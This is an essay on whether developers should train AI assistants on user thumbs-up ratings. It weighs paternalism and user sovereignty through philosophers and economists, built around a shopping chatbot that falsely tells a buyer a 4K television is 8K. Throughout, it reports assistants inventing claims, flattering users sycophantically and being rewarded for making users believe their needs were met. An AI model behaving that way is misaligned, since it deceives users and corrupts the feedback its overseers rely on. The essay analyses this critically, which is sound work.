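# Should AI developers defer to user ratings? User sovereignty, designer paternalism and the problem of believed fulfilment

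## What a user rating is and how it trains an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. A user rating is a person's judgment of an assistant's answer, often given by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down beneath it. Developers use these ratings to train later versions of the assistant to give answers that people rate highly. They also compare the ratings of candidate versions when deciding which one to release.

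People disagree about how much authority ratings deserve. Defenders of user sovereignty argue that the user's verdict should settle whether an assistant served them well, and that it is disrespectful and more dangerous for a developer to substitute its own view of what the user really wanted. Critics argue that a rating shows only that the user believes they got what they wanted, and that this belief can be false.

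### A television and a thumbs up

A shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, which has four times as many pixels as 4K. She asks an online shop's assistant for the cheapest 8K set. The shop stocks three televisions, at $1,860, $1,438 and $1,010, and only the two more expensive ones are 8K. The assistant tells her the $1,010 set is 8K. She buys it and clicks the thumbs up, and a few days later a 4K television arrives.

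The story adapts an exchange from *RLHS* (2025), in which Liang, Hu and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on ratings and then checked whether customers got what they needed. In the original exchange, the store's data didn't give the cheap set's resolution, and the chatbot made up its claim. The original ratings were scores from 1 to 5 or a choice between two stores, whereas the shopper in this story clicks a thumb.

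Her click was sincere. When she made it, she had a quick answer and a good price, and she believed she had an 8K television.

### What counts as a rating

A rating can be a thumb, a heart or other emoji, a number of stars, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Developers also track behaviour that isn't an explicit rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes training Meta's assistant on heart reactions, mentions whether a user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message and whether the user comes back the next day. These signals are harder to interpret, since someone may come back because the first answer failed.

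Real ratings are scarce. About 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant received a heart. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them as a warm way to end a chat. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users staying. An increase of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This correlation doesn't show that the assistant had served those users well.

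### From the click to a different assistant

Suppose the shop's developer trains its assistant roughly as Meta's team did. The shopper's click first becomes a row of data containing the recent conversation (up to ten turns in Meta's system), her last message, the assistant's answer, and a label. The label is 1 for a positive reaction and 0 for none, so silence and dislike get the same label. The row doesn't include the television's true resolution. Meta's team assembled a million rows and, because hearts are rare, oversampled them until they made up a tenth of the set.

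The developer then trains a reward model on the rows. This is a second language model that takes a conversation as input and gives out a number, in Meta's case the estimated probability *p* that the answer will get a heart. Training adjusts it to shrink a penalty,

$$-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

where *y* is the label. If the model had given the false 8K answer a probability of 0.1 and the shopper clicked anyway, the penalty is about 2.3. At 0.9 it would have been about 0.1. So training pushes *p* up for that answer and for answers that resemble it. On conversations held back from training, Meta's reward model scored a hearted answer above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

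For a choice between two answers the arithmetic is a little different. The standard formula, called Bradley-Terry after the statisticians who proposed it, gives each answer a score *r* and puts the chance that people choose A over B at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If three in four people prefer the false television answer to an honest one, the false answer scores about 1.1 points higher. Comparisons are only slightly better for training than separate thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair, trained on the rest as if each answer had been rated on its own, and lost only 3% in accuracy.

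Next the developer changes the assistant itself. The assistant produces several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the assistant's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Meta's team drew four answers at a time and trained towards the best. Unchecked, this can drag an assistant towards any odd text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for straying from its earlier self. In the standard version, which Liang and colleagues set out, training maximises the average of

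$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the probability that the assistant in training gives that answer, and π with the subscript "ref" is the probability that the earlier version gives it. The number β sets how strongly the assistant is penalized for departing from the earlier version. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

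User ratings are usually one reward among several. Meta's team fixed the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users. Compared with the version trained without hearts, the one with the middle weight drew 9.7% more hearts and the one with the highest weight drew 28% more. From a base of 0.1%, the 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The version with the highest weight also had a noticeably bubblier tone and used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%, because users often heart a farewell. Users presumably weren't asking for more goodbyes, but training reinforces whatever tends to accompany the hearts.

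The shopper's click is one row in a million, so it would not make the assistant any worse on its own. But if many shoppers reward confident claims that a cheap product fits the need, the reward model will give such claims high scores, and it has no product sheet to check them against. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and concluded that it was likely to help only with tone and style. They list factual answers that are "perceived as correct" among the things that tended to receive hearts.

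Everyone who uses a given version of an assistant gets the same weights, so people who have never rated an answer still receive answers shaped by the few who do. Meta's use of heart ratings affected only the users in its test, but in April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with thumbs data as an added reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days later because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree or flatter where the facts do not warrant it. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the use of thumbs data, had combined to cause the problem.

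Developers can also use ratings to decide which version of an assistant to release. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts closely tracked the change in hearts from live users (a correlation of 0.95). Han and colleagues suggest using that score, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. OpenAI tries candidate versions on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. It released the April update despite the doubts of some expert testers because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

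### Users and paid raters

Much of what developers call human feedback comes from paid annotators rather than users. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these annotators compare answers using the developer's guidelines. Meta's helpfulness and safety rewards came from such annotators, and only the hearts came from users.

The difference matters in the television example, because a paid rater who compares two answers about 8K sets doesn't want a television and won't be getting one. But the rater may have the product sheet and instructions to mark down false claims. Han and colleagues complain that RLHF therefore trains towards "proxy preferences defined by researchers". They seem right about this, because a developer that defers to its paid raters is deferring in part to its own guidelines. Ratings can also come from a third source, a language model. Liang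 and colleagues used one in place of customers when they built their training data.

Developers disclose a little about how they use each source. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), lists thumbs up and thumbs down among the signals the company uses to teach its models. Anthropic's consumer help page *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks either thumb, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may train models on it. A Chinese-language version of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes paid workers, recruited through data-work platforms, who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

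The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company trained the model on data from user interactions, which may include chats that users report through the thumbs buttons. It also mentions preference data for reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether users or paid workers supplied it. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, in which researchers at Trinity College Dublin assessed 80 summaries, also found vague and incomplete information across them.

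None of these documents from OpenAI and Anthropic gives a figure for how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, gives the best general indication. It reports that human feedback still has a central role in training, although developers now also use synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave. It adds that most collections of human feedback capture short-term preferences.

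### Four guides for the developer

The shop's developer has to decide whether the assistant served the shopper well, and so whether to train it to give more answers like the one she got. The developer could base this decision on any of four verdicts.

The immediate rating is the easiest to collect. She gave it at the end of the chat, before she knew the result, and it was a thumbs up, so the false answer counts as a success. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as today's default, where success is whatever the user endorses when the exchange ends.

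The developer could instead wait until the television has arrived and ask her again. This hindsight rating would presumably be a thumbs down. It is still her own judgment, but the developer has to follow up with her, and the rating depends on which facts she happens to learn. If the assistant had wrongly told her that the shop stocked no 8K sets, she would have bought nothing and had no reason to change her mind. The human experiment by Liang and colleagues had the same limitation, since only participants who bought something learned more about their choice.

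A third option is to look up the television's resolution and predict what she would say if she knew it. This is an informed-user standard, and theories of the informed user differ over how much else the developer may correct. The prediction is easy for a television but would be much harder if she had asked whether to leave her husband. Liang and colleagues' training method falls between a hindsight rating and a prediction, because a language model simulates the outcome and an evaluator sees the simulation before giving a rating.

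Finally, the developer could judge the answer by its own view of what is good for her. If it thinks 8K is a waste of money in an ordinary living room, it would again count the false answer as a success, because she paid $428 less than the cheapest real 8K set costs and will barely notice the difference. She would reject that reason.

In practice, it may be difficult to tell whether a developer is predicting a user's informed verdict or judging what is good for her. The difference shows when she disagrees. If she learns that the set is 4K and says she is happy with it, the prediction was wrong, but a developer who thinks it knows what is good for her can still stand by its judgment.

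### Fulfilment and paternalism

The dispute over these guides draws on an older one about what makes a life go well. According to desire-satisfaction theories of well-being, people are better off to the extent that they get what they want. The main rivals are hedonism, which holds that pleasure is what counts, and objective-list theories, which hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. On the usual reading of desire-satisfaction theories, people get what they want only if the world is actually as they want it to be. The shopper who wants an 8K television has actual fulfilment only if she has one. If she merely thinks she has one, that is believed fulfilment.

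Users can also give a thumbs down when their desire was fulfilled. If the assistant had sold her a real 8K set, she might have watched ordinary broadcasts on it, seen no improvement, decided that the shop had cheated her and clicked the thumbs down. A rating also doesn't show which desire it concerns. She wanted a low price and a quick answer too, and she got both, so her thumbs up was partly accurate.

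Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Soft paternalism interferes only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides informed, voluntary choices. In designer paternalism, an assistant's developer tries to benefit users by replacing their verdicts with its own judgment of what is good for them or what they really wanted. If a developer discounts the shopper's thumbs up because she did not know the set was 4K, that is soft paternalism at most, and some philosophers would not call it paternalism at all. Steering her to a 4K set when she knows the difference and has asked for 8K is hard paternalism.

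An assistant can also disagree with a user without overriding them. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer a mode that aims at long-term well-being. To avoid paternalism, they would make the mode opt-in, have the assistant give reasons when it pushes back, and let the user overrule it. In the shop, this could mean only telling her that the $1,010 set is 4K and letting her buy it anyway.

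## Philosophical and economic arguments for deferring to users' verdicts

Philosophers and economists have long argued about when it is acceptable to overrule people's choices for their own good, including choices about what to buy, how much to save and whether to smoke. Four of their arguments bear on whether a developer should defer to user ratings, though all four are weaker when applied to ratings instead of choices.

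The arguments differ in how far they depend on users being right. The knowledge argument depends on users usually judging their own case correctly. The incentive argument depends only on the weaker claim that users go wrong less often than the people who would overrule them. The respect and power arguments hold even when a user is plainly mistaken. According to the respect argument, overruling people wrongs them even if it helps them. According to the power argument, no single firm should have so much influence over how millions of people live, however good its judgment.

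### Ratings are not purchases

When the shopper pays $1,010 for a television, her decision determines what goes in her own living room, and nobody has to interpret it. She may regret the purchase, but only her thumbs up can be false, because it is a report on how the assistant did. The developer pools that rating with a million others and uses the result to shape answers for other people.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of letting adults run their own lives, limits that defence to conduct that mainly concerns the person who engages in it. Mill thought society could step in where conduct harms other people's interests. Buying a television mainly concerns the shopper, but a rating that changes what the assistant tells the next customer at least partly concerns others. So the shopper could have complete authority over her purchase without any right to have her rating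 govern other people's answers.

The purchase also cost her money, while the click was free. This difference matters for consumer sovereignty, the economists' version of the idea. William Hutt, who named it in the 1930s, mainly meant the power consumers have over what producers make, because they can buy or refuse to buy. The term has a second sense, that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. Users have Hutt's kind of power when they cancel a subscription or move to a rival assistant, but clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only gives the developer information, and the developer decides what to do with it.

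Before a user rates an answer, the developer has already chosen whether to offer a heart, a star score or a comparison, when to ask, and how heavily to weigh the rating against other rewards. Meta's two weights for hearts produced different assistants, both of which deferred to users in some sense. A developer therefore cannot follow the instruction "defer to the user" until someone at the firm chooses a weight.

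### Users know their own aims and circumstances

According to the knowledge argument, whether an answer served someone depends on their aims and circumstances, which they know better than a distant developer can. The user's verdict is therefore usually more accurate than the developer's, so a developer who wants to serve users well should go by it.

Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and situation far better than anyone else could. He wrote that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. The economist Joel Waldfogel found a little evidence for this in a holiday-season study, in which people valued things they had bought for themselves about 18% more than gifts from friends and family. If the people who know someone best misjudge what they value, a software company probably will too.

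The most detailed version comes from Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*. They criticise a programme in behavioural economics that aims to correct people's mistakes by those people's own standards, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. They accept the aim but ask whether a policymaker could ever know enough to achieve it. The question comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they needed existed only in pieces, scattered among the people directly involved.

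They list six things that a paternalist must know. Suppose a developer suspects that writers reward an assistant for praising their drafts, and wants to discount those ratings. Applied to this case, the list looks like this:

- What each writer truly wants from feedback, which might be accuracy or might be the nerve to finish.
- How much of the thumbs up is due to the praise. Too large a discount would make the assistant needlessly harsh.
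- What writers already do to protect themselves, such as ignoring compliments or showing the draft to a blunt friend.
- How biases interact. Praise may offset a writer's excessive self-doubt, in which case removing it leaves her judgment worse than before.
- Whether writers will stop protecting themselves once the assistant does it for them.
- How all of this varies from one writer to the next.

A policymaker who lacks this knowledge, Rizzo and Whitman warn, will tend to substitute its own preferences.

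People differ widely in how they weigh the present against the future. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, cite a study in which 29% of people gave too much weight to the present when money was at stake, while 37% gave too much weight to the future. A policy that nudged everyone towards saving would have pushed more of these people in the wrong direction than in the right one. When food was at stake, 15% gave too much weight to the present and 7% to the future.

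Rizzo and Whitman were replying to Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and leading advocate of such policies, who had argued that a planner might have more information than the people choosing and might not share their biases. They object that Sunstein assumes the knowledge problem is already solved. But Sunstein's argument is stronger for the developer of an assistant than for a legislature. A legislature has to set one tax or one default for everyone, while an assistant can treat each user differently and draw on a whole conversation. The developer may also know facts that the user doesn't, such as the television's resolution.

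The shopper's rating shows one limit of the knowledge argument. She knew that she wanted 8K but not that the set was 4K, and her thumbs up reflected both her preference and her mistake about the set. Her special knowledge covers only what she wanted. Mill described a related limit in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He trusted buyers to judge everyday goods but doubted that people without an education could judge the worth of one. A student's rating of an AI tutor seems to fall under this exception, since the student may well prefer a tutor that simply hands over the answers.

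The other limit of the knowledge argument comes from pooling ratings. In a passage that Rizzo and Whitman quote, Hayek wrote that people's local knowledge is useful only if the decisions that depend on it are left to them or made with their "active cooperation". A thumbs rating allows very little cooperation. A writer who clicks thumbs down cannot explain that she wanted the harsh version because the draft is due on Friday. And once the developer pools her click with everyone else's, she is likely to get praise anyway if three in four writers like it. Pooling is more like a planner's survey than a market, and it has the same one-size-fits-all problem that Rizzo and Whitman find in paternalist policies. So the knowledge argument is a good reason to let each user instruct her own assistant, but a much weaker reason to train everybody's assistant on pooled ratings.

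### The people who overrule users have interests and make errors

People who correct others' mistakes also make mistakes, and how many they make depends partly on what they stand to lose and who is trying to mislead them. Users bear most of the consequences of a bad answer, so developers have less reason to find out the truth. According to the incentive argument, a developer's corrections will therefore probably contain more errors than the verdicts they replace. Glaeser (2006) makes this argument about governments in *Paternalism and Psychology*, using three small models. Each model works differently when the paternalist is a firm and the verdict is a rating.

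In the first model, someone is deciding whether to take up an activity such as smoking. It brings a benefit *B*, and its true cost is *C* + ε, which is more than *B*. People who know the true cost abstain, and people who think the cost is only *C* go ahead and lose out. Learning the truth takes effort, and *K*(*P*) is the cost of having a probability *P* of knowing it. Before looking into the matter, people think it equally likely that the activity costs *C* + ε or *C* − ε. They therefore keep investigating until

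$$K'(P)=\tfrac12\,(C+\varepsilon-B)$$

The left side is the cost of a little more certainty, and the right side is the loss they would avoid, multiplied by the one-half chance that the cost is high. An official who decides on their behalf cares about their welfare too, but less than they do, by a factor β below 1. The official's probability of knowing the truth, π, satisfies

$$K'(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\beta\,(C+\varepsilon-B)$$

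Each gain in certainty takes more effort than the last, so the official, who cares less than the person affected, stops sooner. If the effort rises with the square of the probability of learning the truth, an official who cares a tenth as much is a tenth as likely to learn it. Glaeser concedes that governments may have better ways of learning, and that one investigation can serve many people. Both points apply to a developer, which can check a product sheet once for all its customers.

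He supports the model with evidence that people make fewer errors when more is at stake. For example, patients shop around more for cheap drugs when they have no insurance or will be taking a drug regularly. In one variation on Solomon Asch's experiments, which tested whether people go along with a group's wrong answer, raising the stakes halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This is a problem for the argument for deferring to users, since people often turn to an assistant for questions they find hard.

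The second model adds a firm that profits from other people's errors. It earns *J* from each of *N* people who take up the activity, and it can pay to spread the belief that the cost is low. The cost of persuasion depends on the size of the audience, through a function *g*, and on how much error the firm wants to create, through a function *h*. The firm spends until

$$NJ=g(N)\,h'(1-P)\quad\text{or}\quad NJ=g(1)\,h'(1-\pi)$$

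where the equation on the left applies if people decide for themselves and the one on the right applies if one official decides for them all. Persuading millions costs more than persuading one person, so *g*(*N*) is larger than *g*(1), and the official ends up more deceived than the public. As rough support, Glaeser notes that the American health sector spent $209 million on lobbying in 2000, while Pfizer alone later spent $2.96 billion on advertising in a single year.

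In the television case, the persuader is the assistant, the product the shopper was about to rate. Persuading a million users costs little more than persuading one, because a single round of training changes what all of them hear. If *g*(*N*) is no larger than *g*(1), the two equations are identical and the public loses its advantage. So the model gives little reason to trust ratings over a developer's judgment when the assistant is the source of the error.

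The third model compares buying with voting. A voter who thinks she has a probability *q* of deciding an election will investigate only up to the point where

$$K'(P)=\tfrac12\,q\,(C+\varepsilon-B)$$

Even a voter who greatly overestimates her influence by putting *q* at 5% has only a twentieth of a buyer's incentive to get things right. Glaeser cites a 1998 poll in which 63% of respondents thought the United States spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare, its health programme for older people.

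He doesn't discuss ratings, but a rating that the developer pools with a million others is much more like a vote than a purchase. The shopper had good reason to choose the television carefully, but almost no reason to take the same care over a rating. Majorities can still judge well in this model if people's information is not too closely correlated and most of them are better informed than the rest. But when a single assistant has told thousands of people the same falsehood, their errors are closely correlated.

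Developers also have a stake in high ratings. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) distinguishes between the measures that a developer might train on. Feedback that tracks users' benefit creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction is an imperfect proxy for benefit, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the proxy has failed but doesn't fix it because doing so would reduce engagement. Using measures tied to retention or revenue is in itself a conflict of interest. Meta's hearts are hard to classify because they express satisfaction, but the team also valued them as a sign that users would stay.

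A developer who defers to ratings may therefore be following its own interests. The incentive argument still gives a reason for suspicion, but of whichever option profits the developer. If a developer overrules users to make its assistant less flattering, and expects fewer hearts and less use as a result, there is little reason to doubt its motives, though it may still be careless or wrong. The shopper should be suspicious if the developer steers her to a 4K set because it earns more on those, and just as suspicious if it keeps training on thumbs-up ratings that it knows flattery has inflated.

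### Overruling people can wrong them even when it helps

In 1972 the economist Abba Lerner recalled that when he was a child, he told a teacher he wanted something and she replied, "You do not want that." He was upset that she denied he knew his own mind, and would have minded less if she had said that he couldn't have it or that it was wicked to want it.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin explains what is wrong with this kind of treatment in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). In her account, a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because they think their own judgment is better. The insult lies in the motive, so it remains even if the judgment is correct and the outcome is good.

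The respect argument applies this to assistants. Competent adults have authority over their own interests and other matters that are theirs to decide. A developer that takes over such a matter because it thinks it would do better than the user fails to respect that authority, which is wrong in itself. So it should not replace the user's verdict with its own, even if she would be better off.

Whether a developer should defer to a user depends largely on what the user has the authority to decide. The shopper has authority over her budget and her choice of television, but it is much less obvious that she has authority over how much weight a company gives a click when it trains its own product. A developer can also doubt a person's report without overriding her will. If she says that the set is 8K, a salesman doesn't insult her by pointing out that it is 4K, though he would by saying that she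 doesn't really want 8K. On this view, a developer respects the shopper's aim if it discounts her thumbs up because the assistant's claim was false, but not if it counts the sale as a success because 4K is good enough for her.

Shiffrin's account also allows a developer to act for its own reasons. Her main example is a legal doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call this paternalistic because the weaker party agreed to the terms. Shiffrin replies that a court may refuse simply because it doesn't want to help one person exploit another, without assuming that the weaker party is incompetent. Similarly, a developer may refuse to build an assistant that lies, however highly users rate the lies, because it doesn't want to deceive people. Users who liked the old answers have lost something they enjoyed, but the developer hasn't claimed to know their good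 better than they do. However, a developer can also claim this motive when it isn't the real one.

The respect argument is strongest when a user has told the assistant what she wants on a matter that is plainly her own. Suppose a writer asks for encouragement and no criticism, knowing that the assistant will leave out faults it could have named. If the developer decides that she needs criticism anyway, this is hard paternalism, and she can object even if the criticism improves her book. A thumbs up given afterwards is not an instruction of this kind, so it is unclear how a developer could disrespect it, except by denying that she gave it.

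### One firm's view of the good would reach millions

A doctor who meddles affects only their own patients, while a developer can change an assistant for everyone who uses it. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) uses this difference to argue that nudging, combined with AI on a large scale, threatens to turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". Nudging means steering people's choices without removing any of their options, as a default pension does.

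The argument starts from a prediction that people will make more and more of their decisions with the help of AI. Whoever controls the assistants can then apply one set of criteria across almost every area of life. They can also steer each person differently, which makes the steering harder to resist. People can argue in public about a warning label that appears on every can of soda, but if only some people see a warning, and each sees a different one, they have no shared experience to argue about.

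Koralus also worries that steering people's choices could limit what they learn. In his view, science and markets correct their errors because many people try different things and respond to the results. People who choose through an assistant will rarely consider the options that its built-in model rules out, so they have fewer chances to discover that the model is wrong. They also work out what they value partly by making decisions, and steering may limit this too. He gives the example of final-salary pensions, which for decades required no planning from many employees and probably left them less prepared when the system changed. A new default that suits them today could also leave them less prepared for later changes.

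He concludes that a firm should not steer people towards its own view of their good, even if that view is currently right, because steering damages their ability to notice when it stops being right. The power argument therefore does not depend on users being correct. They may make worse decisions than the firm would on any given day and still be better off in the long run if they keep the ability to learn.

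Sunstein answers critics of nudging by arguing that some influence is unavoidable, since every choice comes in some frame and every form has some default. Koralus replies that many different frames lead to the same choices, and that arrangements nobody designed differ from planned ones, as a city that grew street by street differs from one that planners laid out. This seems right about cities and perhaps about pensions, but there is no undesigned assistant, because developers have to train it on something, and whatever they pick will affect how it answers. Sunstein's point is therefore harder to rebut for assistants than for the cases he wrote about.

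Pooled ratings replace one firm's view with the views of many users, but they still produce one assistant for everyone, and the firm still chooses the signal and its weight. A central system can spread an error to many people even when no one is acting paternalistically, as with the extra goodbyes at Meta. Koralus notes that central criteria also invite gaming, as when agencies sell businesses ways to appear in ChatGPT's answers. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be another target. He proposes that an assistant should ask users questions and help them reason to their own conclusions, but users might not rate that behaviour highly.

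Still, the power argument partly supports the use of ratings. A developer that ignores them has only its own opinion of how well it is doing, and a wave of thumbs-down ratings is one of the few ways users of a centrally run system can object. This is a stronger reason to collect ratings and take bad ones seriously than to train an assistant to get as many good ones as possible.

### The fiduciary reply

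People who want developers to rely more on their own judgment can point out that nobody expects a surgeon to defer to patients' star ratings. We let doctors, lawyers and trustees use their judgment on our behalf because they have strict obligations to us. The legal term for a person in this position is "fiduciary".

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes the same standard for chatbots that come across as advisers, and notes that no fiduciary duty currently applies to them. He accepts that an assistant that corrects or warns people may satisfy them less in the short run. A patient may be just as frustrated with a doctor who refuses a harmful request, but few people would want the doctor to give in.

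In Lange's more detailed account, a person or firm becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act in someone's interest while holding discretion over things that matter to that person's welfare, if the person reasonably relies on the undertaking. If a developer designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned, and people come to depend on it over months, the developer has given that undertaking even if its terms of service deny it. Months of using a general-purpose assistant that the user has configured and confided in would qualify, but a single visit to a shop's chatbot probably wouldn't.

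Four duties follow. Loyalty requires the developer to put users' interests before its own, and care requires it to learn what it needs to know to judge competently. Candour requires it to tell users the facts they need to protect themselves. Good faith limits the purposes for which it may use its control over the assistant.

The duty of loyalty is meant to deal with the incentive argument, and the duty of care with the knowledge argument. Lange's case for care is persuasive. A user who reads one conversation at a time may not notice that months of flattery have changed how she sees herself, but the developer can see such patterns across many users. A developer that could discover the harm but doesn't look has breached its duty, even if the harm couldn't have been prevented. By this standard, a developer that trained on ratings and looked no further would fail its users.

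Loyalty is harder to secure. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a developer may be training its assistant on the same measure that earns it money. Lange holds that a fiduciary must eliminate such a conflict, or else neutralise it, or else stop the activity. He suggests separating the engagement teams from the design teams, appointing independent reviewers and recording the reasons for each decision. He admits that this will work only if engineers find a way to separate engagement from what the assistant is trained to do. The duty of care eases the knowledge problem but worsens the power problem, because the developer must watch users more closely to detect what they can't see. Lange acknowledges that this gives the developer more power over them.

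Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that courts couldn't enforce the duties at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might prevent stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his account to long-term use of assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation.

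A developer could, however, fully meet the duties of loyalty, care and candour and still override its users' choices. Lange describes one that decides its users would be better served by an assistant that pushes back more often, and makes the change even though its own projections show that engagement will fall. It announces the change in advance and explains its reasons, but the update overrides the settings of some users who had configured the assistant to work with them in a particular way.

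Lange argues that the developer has still breached good faith, even if it is right about what is good for these users, because they signed up for an assistant and not for the developer's vision of how they should live. He compares the developer to a trustee who makes money for the beneficiary through competent investments but chooses them to suit her own ideology. The fiduciary theory was supposed to license the developer's judgment, but here it leads back to the respect argument, because a fiduciary may judge how to serve users' aims but may not replace those aims with its own.

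Lange's restriction still leaves developers free to design a new assistant as they like, since users can see what they are signing up for. He also allows changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse. For changes based on the developer's view of users' welfare, he asks for a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. Erickson takes a similar position. In his example, an assistant asked about vaping may warn the user of the risks but should still be able to give the information.

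A user who has heard months of praise may now sincerely prefer it. Lange concedes that the developer is making a judgment when it decides whether this is a preference to respect or a harm she can't see. He wants independent reviewers to be able to check that judgment, so that the developer's decision isn't final.

Good faith also seems to limit deference to ratings. When a developer trains an update on other people's ratings, it changes the assistant a user has configured without her authorisation. Lange mentions the April 2025 ChatGPT update as one that disrupted people's established use of the assistant. The developer would owe such users notice and an explanation whether it based the change on its own theory of their welfare or on other people's ratings.

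## The objection that ratings record only believed fulfilment

When the shopper clicked the thumbs up, she believed that she had bought an 8K television. Critics object that if a developer trains an assistant on many ratings like hers, the assistant may get better at making users believe they got what they wanted when they didn't.

### The argument in steps

The objection starts from a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being and runs as follows:

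1. What benefits a person is that the thing she wants actually happens.
2. Whether it happens is one fact and whether she believes it happened is another. Either can be true without the other.
3. A sincere user rates an answer by what she believes when she clicks.
4. So her rating shows that her desire was fulfilled only if her belief is true.
5. Training on ratings makes highly rated answers more likely, whether or not the beliefs behind the ratings are true.
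6. Such training therefore rewards the assistant for producing the belief. It rewards real success only because success is one way of producing the belief.

Heathwood (2006) explains in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that, on the standard version of step 1, a person's desire can be satisfied without her feeling satisfied. She can also feel satisfied when her desire has not been fulfilled. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives the example of a man who believes that he has good friends, knows a lot about science and has created things of lasting value. He will probably feel satisfied with his life, even if he is wrong about all three.

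Some arithmetic shows why step 6 matters. Suppose an assistant really fulfils a share *s* of requests, and users wrongly believe that it fulfilled a share *b* of the rest. If they recognise every real success and click thumbs up whenever they think they got what they wanted, the share of thumbs up is

$$s+(1-s)\,b$$

With *s* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.5, 80% of the ratings are positive. The developer could reach 90% by helping more people, which would raise *s* to 0.8, or by fooling more of those it fails, which would raise *b* to 0.75. The ratings would be the same either way. The more convincing the assistant is when it fails, the less its ratings improve when it fulfils more requests. If *b* is 0.9, fulfilling another ten requests in every hundred adds only one positive rating.

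Experiments like the one Liang and colleagues ran on shoppers are needed to find out how often users are wrong, since the objection itself does not establish this. People usually notice when a program crashes or a cake fails to rise, but the objection is strongest when results come late or never, and when the user learns about them mainly from the assistant.

How easily believed and actual fulfilment can differ also depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a joke wants to be amused, and if she is amused, she has got what she wanted. When a desire is for a state of mind, believed and actual fulfilment can hardly differ. They can easily differ when the desire is for something in the world, such as a correct dose or an 8K television. Many conversations involve both kinds of desire. A person who describes a bad day to an assistant may want to feel understood, or may want someone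 to actually understand.

### The deceived businessman

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, questions the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If it were true, a man whose friends betrayed him and ridiculed him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as they stayed polite to his face. The philosopher Shelly Kagan combined several such misfortunes in the life of a businessman who dies content, wrongly believing that his wife loves him, that people respect him and that his company is a success. Philosophers usually compare him with a second man who feels the same throughout his life but whose beliefs are true.

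Both men would have given their lives five stars if asked. Collecting more ratings from them or from people like them wouldn't help distinguish the deceived men from the others, because both groups would keep giving the same ratings. A developer who collects more ratings can reduce the effect of careless clicks, but not of a false belief that all the raters share.

Nagel also argues that the harm explains the distress, and not the other way round. On the natural view, he writes, discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. Similarly, when the shopper is disappointed to see the 4K label, she is reacting to a failure that happened in the shop. The failure would have been just as real if she had never read the label.

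Some philosophers doubt that we can learn much about well-being from the deceived businessman. According to *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, people usually prefer the undeceived life, but two structural problems with the comparison make this preference unreliable evidence for a theory of well-being. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, argues that the case need not support the view that happiness must be well informed to count as welfare. Kagan, in *Me and My Life*, distinguishes a person's being well-off from their life going well, so one could hold that the businessman was well-off even though his life went badly.

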